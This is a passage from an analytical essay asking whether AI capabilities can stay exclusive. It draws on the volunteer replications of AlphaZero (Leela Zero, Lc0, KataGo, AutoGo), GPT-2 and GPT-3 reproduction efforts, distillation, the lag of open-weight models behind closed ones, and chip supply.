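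Facebook's engineers also ran 32 self-play programs on each GPU, so that it could evaluate up to 128 positions together, and used lower-precision arithmetic. These changes brought one V100 GPU to roughly half the speed of one of AlphaGo Zero's self-play machines. The engineers traced some weak play to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale signals using stored averages. These averages lagged behind the changing weights, so the team recalculated them after every 1,000 training steps.

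Such problems are hard to find because the program still plays and learns, only less well. Lc0's developers described Test30 as "test10 without the bugs", which means their volunteers had spent part of 2018 generating games for a faulty run.

### KataGo's savings

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote KataGo, which showed that one person's ideas could replace some of the hardware. It keeps AlphaZero's basic loop but learns more from each game. AlphaZero's network learns only who won and which moves the search preferred. KataGo's network also learns to predict things like which player will own each point on the board at the end, so one game provides hundreds of extra answers to learn from. Its layers combine information from the whole board, which helps it connect distant fights. KataGo also varies the amount of search from move to move.

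In its first run, KataGo trained from random play on about 30 GPUs for a week. It ended slightly weaker than LZ130, a 15-block Leela Zero network that probably played at professional level or slightly better on a good home computer. The second run used 28 GPUs and reached about the full strength of ELF OpenGo, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

| Program | Computing used | GPU-years | Trained from |
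|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, main run | 2,000 GPUs for 16 days | 88 | Random play |
| KataGo, first run | About 30 GPUs for a week | 0.6 | Random play |
| KataGo, second run | About 12,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 | Random play |
| AutoGo (2026) | About 3,000 GPU-hours, a preliminary figure | 0.3 | Play against KataGo |

By these figures, KataGo needed about one-sixtieth of Facebook's computing power to reach similar strength. Jang puts the saving at 40-fold. Both projects trained on V100s, so most of the saving came from better methods. Wu had advantages that the first volunteers lacked, including more than a year of other people's published experiments.

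### AutoGo and the coding agents

Jang built AutoGo, the last program in the table, largely by instructing Anthropic's Claude models, which wrote the code and ran the experiments. A $10,000 grant from the computing company Prime Intellect covered the costs. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spent about $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final run.

On 6 April 2026 AutoGo won 80 of 104 games (77%) against a KataGo network on the full 19 × 19 board. It did about equally well as Black (42 of 55) and as White (38 of 49). With 104 games, chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points in either direction. The figure was also published without the amount of search each side used, which can greatly affect a Go program's strength.

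A more serious limitation is that AutoGo had learned from KataGo. Jang said he had trained the version he put online to beat KataGo's networks and was still checking whether the system could learn from scratch. The code for a from-scratch run is dated 26 April, almost three weeks after the match, so the 77% result almost certainly came from a network trained against KataGo. In June, the AutoGo website described the system only as "trained from self-play", which may refer to a newer network or may leave out KataGo's role.

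Part of AutoGo's score could therefore come from weaknesses peculiar to KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an extreme case, a program that beat a KataGo network 99% of the time when KataGo played without search. The program claimed a corner and scattered weak stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed before capturing those stones, so the rules gave it no credit for the territory they stood in. There is no evidence that AutoGo won this way, but its record against KataGo can't show how it would do against other opponents.

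By late May Jang was more modest, writing in *AutoGo*, the introduction to the published code, that his best model "plays OK". It still misjudged which groups of stones were alive and which were doomed. Jang blamed the scoring rules used in training, which count every stone left on the board as alive. Human players agree to remove doomed stones before they count, so a network trained without this step can misread a position that looks settled to them.

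AutoGo is therefore good evidence that copying is cheap once a strong program is available to learn from, but much weaker evidence about the cost of repeating AlphaGo Zero. Jang attributes some of the saving to faster GPUs and a simpler design that alternates between playing games and training. He also found that starting on a 9 × 9 board shortened the early stage of learning.

His experience with the agents is relevant to the missing settings. They were very good at tuning numbers and could carry out almost any experiment he described, but they were poor at choosing the next experiment or noticing that a whole line of work was making no progress. He often had to point them towards a bug before they could find it. He was using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and thought that stronger models might remove these weaknesses.

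In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of papers that August. They made 310 tasks by removing individual graphs of results from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. An agent received a paper without one of its graphs and had 60 minutes and one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU to rebuild the experiment behind that graph. If the full experiment was too large, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version. The agents also had to work out details that the papers left out, much as the Lc0 team had to guess *c*<sub>puct</sub>.

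The team then trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its programmer. Faraday did better than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working alone on 60% of the tasks from scientific fields outside its training. Its average score on those tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. So an agent can learn to get better at replication, and the skill carries over to unfamiliar fields, though the improvement is modest.

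These scores measure the quality of an attempt, and GPT-5.5 also acted as the judge. Falck and colleagues compared its judgments with 117 rankings by human experts, who also preferred Faraday where the judge had favored it. A high score doesn't mean that an agent matched the original result at full size. Facebook's main run used more than five million times as much GPU time as one of these tasks allows, although on older and slower chips. Agents are taking over the programming and guesswork, but a full-size replication still requires paying for the training run.

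## Does this show that an AI capability cannot be kept exclusive?

Not on its own. The Leela projects show that a laboratory cannot keep a game-playing program to itself for long if it publishes the method and outsiders can find the computing power. They are much weaker evidence about capabilities whose developers keep the method secret, or whose training costs more than volunteers can donate. The broader argument runs like this:

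1. DeepMind had the strongest Go and chess programs in the world and far more computing power than any volunteer.
2. It kept the code and the weights private.
3. Outsiders with little money still reached professional strength within about six months, and in chess they probably matched the original within 17.
4. Other AI capabilities are about as easy to copy.
5. So a leading developer can expect to keep an AI capability to itself for a year or two at most.

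This argument is a reconstruction, because writers who have studied the projects tend to draw other lessons from them. Tanksley and Wunsch treat them as a way to check results that a company has only partly documented. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) praises Lc0 for reproducing a result that had been out of reach because it required so much computing power, and adds, "not that the DeepMind team hid anything".

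The phrase "little money" leaves out the work and computing that programmers and other volunteers donated. The same book counts 1,323 changes to Lc0's code and assumes two hours of work for each, which is a guess. That comes to about 2,600 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one programmer. A project that attracted fewer enthusiasts would have had to pay for both the programming and the use of graphics cards.

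The weakest step is the fourth.

### DeepMind gave away the idea

The Leela projects tested what happens when a developer withholds code and weights but publishes the idea, so they don't show whether withholding the idea as well would keep a capability exclusive. Even Facebook, with its own Go researchers, built a superhuman program only after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. Tian complained that DeepMind had not shown which parts of the method mattered, or whether it still worked when the settings changed. Outsiders could still replicate the result knowing only that the method worked as a whole.

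Leading developers now publish much less. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think advances in these areas now spread mainly when employees change companies. Anyone trying to copy a leading model today therefore starts with less information than Pascutto had.

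But a laboratory that wants the best researchers has a reason to publish some of its ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation.

### Go and chess suit volunteers

Go and chess have exact rules, so a program can produce its own training data by playing. Every game also ends with a clear result, so programmers can measure whether a change helped. Tanksley and Wunsch point out that chess had a further advantage because strong conventional programs already existed to test against.

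Self-play is also easy to split among computers in different places, so Lc0 did not need a large cluster, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) notes.

Training a large language model is much harder to split among home computers. AlphaZero's network had 27.6 million weights and fitted easily on a home graphics card. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, more than 6,000 times as many. Its developers had to spread a single copy over many processors, which exchange results throughout every training step. Home computers on ordinary internet connections would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

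Some newer capabilities do resemble Go in having a clear score. A program that attacks software either breaks in or doesn't, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof. A developer can train a model on those results much as AlphaZero trained on wins and losses. This makes feedback easy to get, but the model that learns from it may still be enormous.

### How often do outsiders reproduce AI results?

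People remember Leela Zero and Lc0 because they worked, so a broader sample gives a better idea of how often such attempts succeed. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues chose 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and allowed up to 40 hours of work on each. They set aside eight, including DeepMind's 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo, because they couldn't get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly.

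| What the original researchers had shared | Papers attempted | Reproduced fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Data only | 15 | 5 (33%) |

AlphaGo Zero would not have fitted either row, because Gundersen and colleagues did not attempt papers that relied on data they couldn't get. The Go volunteers could generate the missing data themselves, which they could not have done in most fields.

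The 33% probably understates what a determined group could do. The team ran out of time on 12 of the 22 papers, and 40 hours is less than a sixtieth of the estimate for Lc0's programming. Gundersen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers with newly written code and succeeded with 63.5%. Writing new code is closer to what the Leela programmers did, although Raff chose papers near his own field, which probably helped.

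Several other teams built strong Go programs from the same papers, so success in Go owed little to luck and did not depend on one unusually gifted group. The selection problem comes from using Go and chess to represent AI as a whole.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's language models are a useful comparison because the company withheld much the same things as DeepMind. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, draws on 42 interviews to trace what happened.

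In early 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to produce disinformation. Reproducing the largest one cost $25,000 to $50,000 in computing. Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed a malicious user's access to a similar model by about four to seven months.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours trying to copy GPT-2, using free computing from Google. He announced that he would release the result, but changed his mind after a safety researcher argued that AI developers needed a norm of caution. His model also turned out to be much worse than the original. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a comparable model, Grover, in under two months. The team also withheld its largest version at first, but released it that September, before OpenAI released its own. The delay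 therefore depended partly on other people's cooperation, which OpenAI could not compel.

The main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 was computing power. OpenAI published a paper in May 2020 and sold access to the model, but did not release the weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped lead, set out to reproduce it. Google's free computing program could not supply enough chips, and by December the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, offered its graphics processors in return for help with testing them. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware. In February 2022, 21 months after the paper, EleutherAI released a model about one-ninth the size of GPT-3. Lc0 probably took less time to match AlphaZero.

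Companies did better at replicating GPT-3. The South Korean company Naver announced a model of similar scale, HyperCLOVA, about a year after GPT-3, and DeepMind, Microsoft and others followed. These projects typically needed between $1 million and $10 million of computing. The developers also kept their weights private, so more companies had the capability but the public still had no copy to download. Access began to widen in May 2022, when Meta offered the weights of its own version, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied.

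One of Shevlane's interviewees called OpenAI's advantage in computing power "tiny" and thought it would last "a year, at best". That was about right for rival companies. Another interviewee expected the advantage to grow if training runs began to cost billions, because no cloud provider would give away that much computing power.

Whether an AI capability can be kept exclusive depends on who is trying to replicate it. GPT-3's capabilities stopped being exclusive to OpenAI after about a year, but volunteers took much longer to match them.

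### Cheaper training also helps the leader

Even if the cost of copying a model keeps falling, the leader does not necessarily lose its lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why with a simple model:

$$p = f_a\bigl(f_h(i)\bigr)$$

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training. The function *f<sub>h</sub>* gives the number of calculations that money buys, and *f<sub>a</sub>* gives the performance, *p*, that a model reaches with that many calculations. Better chips improve *f<sub>h</sub>* and better algorithms improve *f<sub>a</sub>*.

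Both kinds of improvement lower the cost of reaching an old level of performance, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The improvements also let a developer that keeps spending the same amount reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect. A small developer can therefore reach last year's best result just as the leader moves on to a better one.

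By their figures for image recognition, chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months. A developer with one-tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait for 3.3 halvings, or about 22 months, to reach the leader's old level. With one-hundredth of the budget, the wait would be about three and a half years. The leader would also improve during that time. The calculation assumes that everyone learns about better algorithms at once, which favors the follower. Language models may not follow the same rates.

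KataGo shows both effects in Go. It reached roughly the strength of Facebook's program with a small fraction of the computing, which made such a program feasible for much smaller teams. But Facebook could have used KataGo's methods on its 2,000 processors to train an even stronger program.

Lc0's target was the AlphaZero that DeepMind had described in 2017, which stayed the same while the volunteers improved their program. The 17 months therefore measure how long the volunteers took to reach a fixed level. If DeepMind had kept improving AlphaZero with the same resources, Lc0 might still have been behind in May 2019.

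Pilz and colleagues also describe cases where followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending now improves them by almost nothing, which the paper calls a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues do not apply this to Go or chess, but it seems to fit the use of Go and chess programs to study openings. A player looking for better openings gains little from a program 1,500 Elo points above the professionals instead of 800. Matches between programs have no such ceiling, because even a small advantage can decide who wins.

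Whether a capability stays exclusive therefore depends partly on what people want it for. A bank defending its computers may need a better model than the attacker's, while an attacker may only need one good enough to break into a system nobody has updated.

### What a short lead is worth

Bostrom argues that even a lead of a few months can give some exclusivity. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator can have an effective monopoly for a while even after explaining it to everyone. During that time the originator can profit from being the only one able to use the idea, or from knowing before anyone else that it works.

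Bostrom worries more that a shorter lead leaves developers less time for safety work. Suppose one company is six months ahead and needs four months to make a powerful system safe. It can do the work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to three months, it must either skip some of the work or risk losing the race. Bostrom thinks openness about source code and scientific results could create this pressure around the arrival of advanced AI. He also sees a benefit, since openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the technology. He favors openness about safety methods and developers' goals, which he expects to do good in both the short and long term.

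The seventeen-month delay is a serious objection to treating the Leela result as proof that secrecy is pointless. That would be a long time for a developer who used it to fix a dangerous flaw, though a short one for a company hoping to depend on a single invention for its income.

Anton Leicht applied the same reasoning to defense in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that publishes interviews on AI risk. If freely available models stay four months behind the American leaders, he said, "You put them on a clock for every defensive operation." Defenders would have about four months to prepare for whatever the leading models had made possible.

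### How far behind are open-weight models now?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the closest modern equivalent to Leela Zero's published networks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models. He took each open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

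On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because a published model doesn't improve until its developer releases a new one.

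The choice of measure makes a large difference. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a different score from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis. By that score, the model was already ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only one of the leading models Willison listed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one fixed set of tests, since every test reflects what its designers found difficult at the time.

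In cybersecurity the gap is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 could still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which it used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

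### Why distillation changes the comparison

These lags, which look shorter than Lc0's 17 months, measure something different. When a company sells access to a language model, another developer can collect many of the model's answers and train its own model to give similar ones, a method called distillation. The second model gains some of the first one's skill without its developer having to discover how the first was trained.

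In Go, the equivalent would have been to send positions to AlphaGo Zero and train a new network on its moves. The volunteers could not do that because DeepMind never offered the program to the public. AutoGo later took a similar shortcut when it trained against KataGo.

Outsiders usually can't tell how much of an open-weight model's skill came from distillation. If much of it did, the three-month lag shows how fast a rival can copy a model that is on sale, and the rival might need far longer to reach the same level alone. The leader could also prevent distillation by keeping its best model for internal use. The present lag is therefore a poor guide to how long an unreleased capability would stay exclusive.

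The two measurements also start from different points. The lags for Leela Zero and Lc0 run from the first public report of the original, while Raschka counts from the day a closed model became available and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The followers differ too, since Moonshot and Amazon pay for their own training runs. Their results show how fast a well-funded company can follow, not how fast volunteers can.

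### Chips

A shortage of computing power slowed the Leela volunteers, and it now limits much richer organizations. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Shortly before the model's weights were due out, Krywko (2026) argued in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing them could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers, since other organizations could then run it.

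That shortage affected people using a finished model. A shortage of training chips would instead delay a developer's next model.

A chip shortage could have a large effect on exclusivity. Suppose, for illustration, that each new Moonshot model starts three months behind the leader. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release. If a chip shortage stretched the interval to 12 months, the lag would grow to 15. This assumes that no other open-weight developer releases a better model in the meantime, and that slower progress doesn't also make each new Moonshot model start further behind.

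However, access to chips can't fully explain today's lags. Amazon can get chips far more easily than Moonshot, yet Amazon's open-weight model is almost twice as far behind. The difference may come from skill, priorities, or a decision to keep stronger models private.

### When two laboratories find the same kind of thing

A developer that publishes and sells nothing can still lose its exclusivity if someone else makes the same discovery independently. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms.

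Neither company needed the other to publish a paper, release weights or sell access to the model involved. Secrecy had not made the ability to find such weaknesses exclusive to either of them. This is a harder test of whether a capability can be kept exclusive than AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind had published its method.

It also compares two similar companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both have enormous computing budgets, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and build broadly similar models, so it is not surprising that they reached similar results at about the same time. It is also unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. A government or company with comparable resources might soon follow them, but a group like the Leela volunteers would have no published method to work from and no model of that strength to run.
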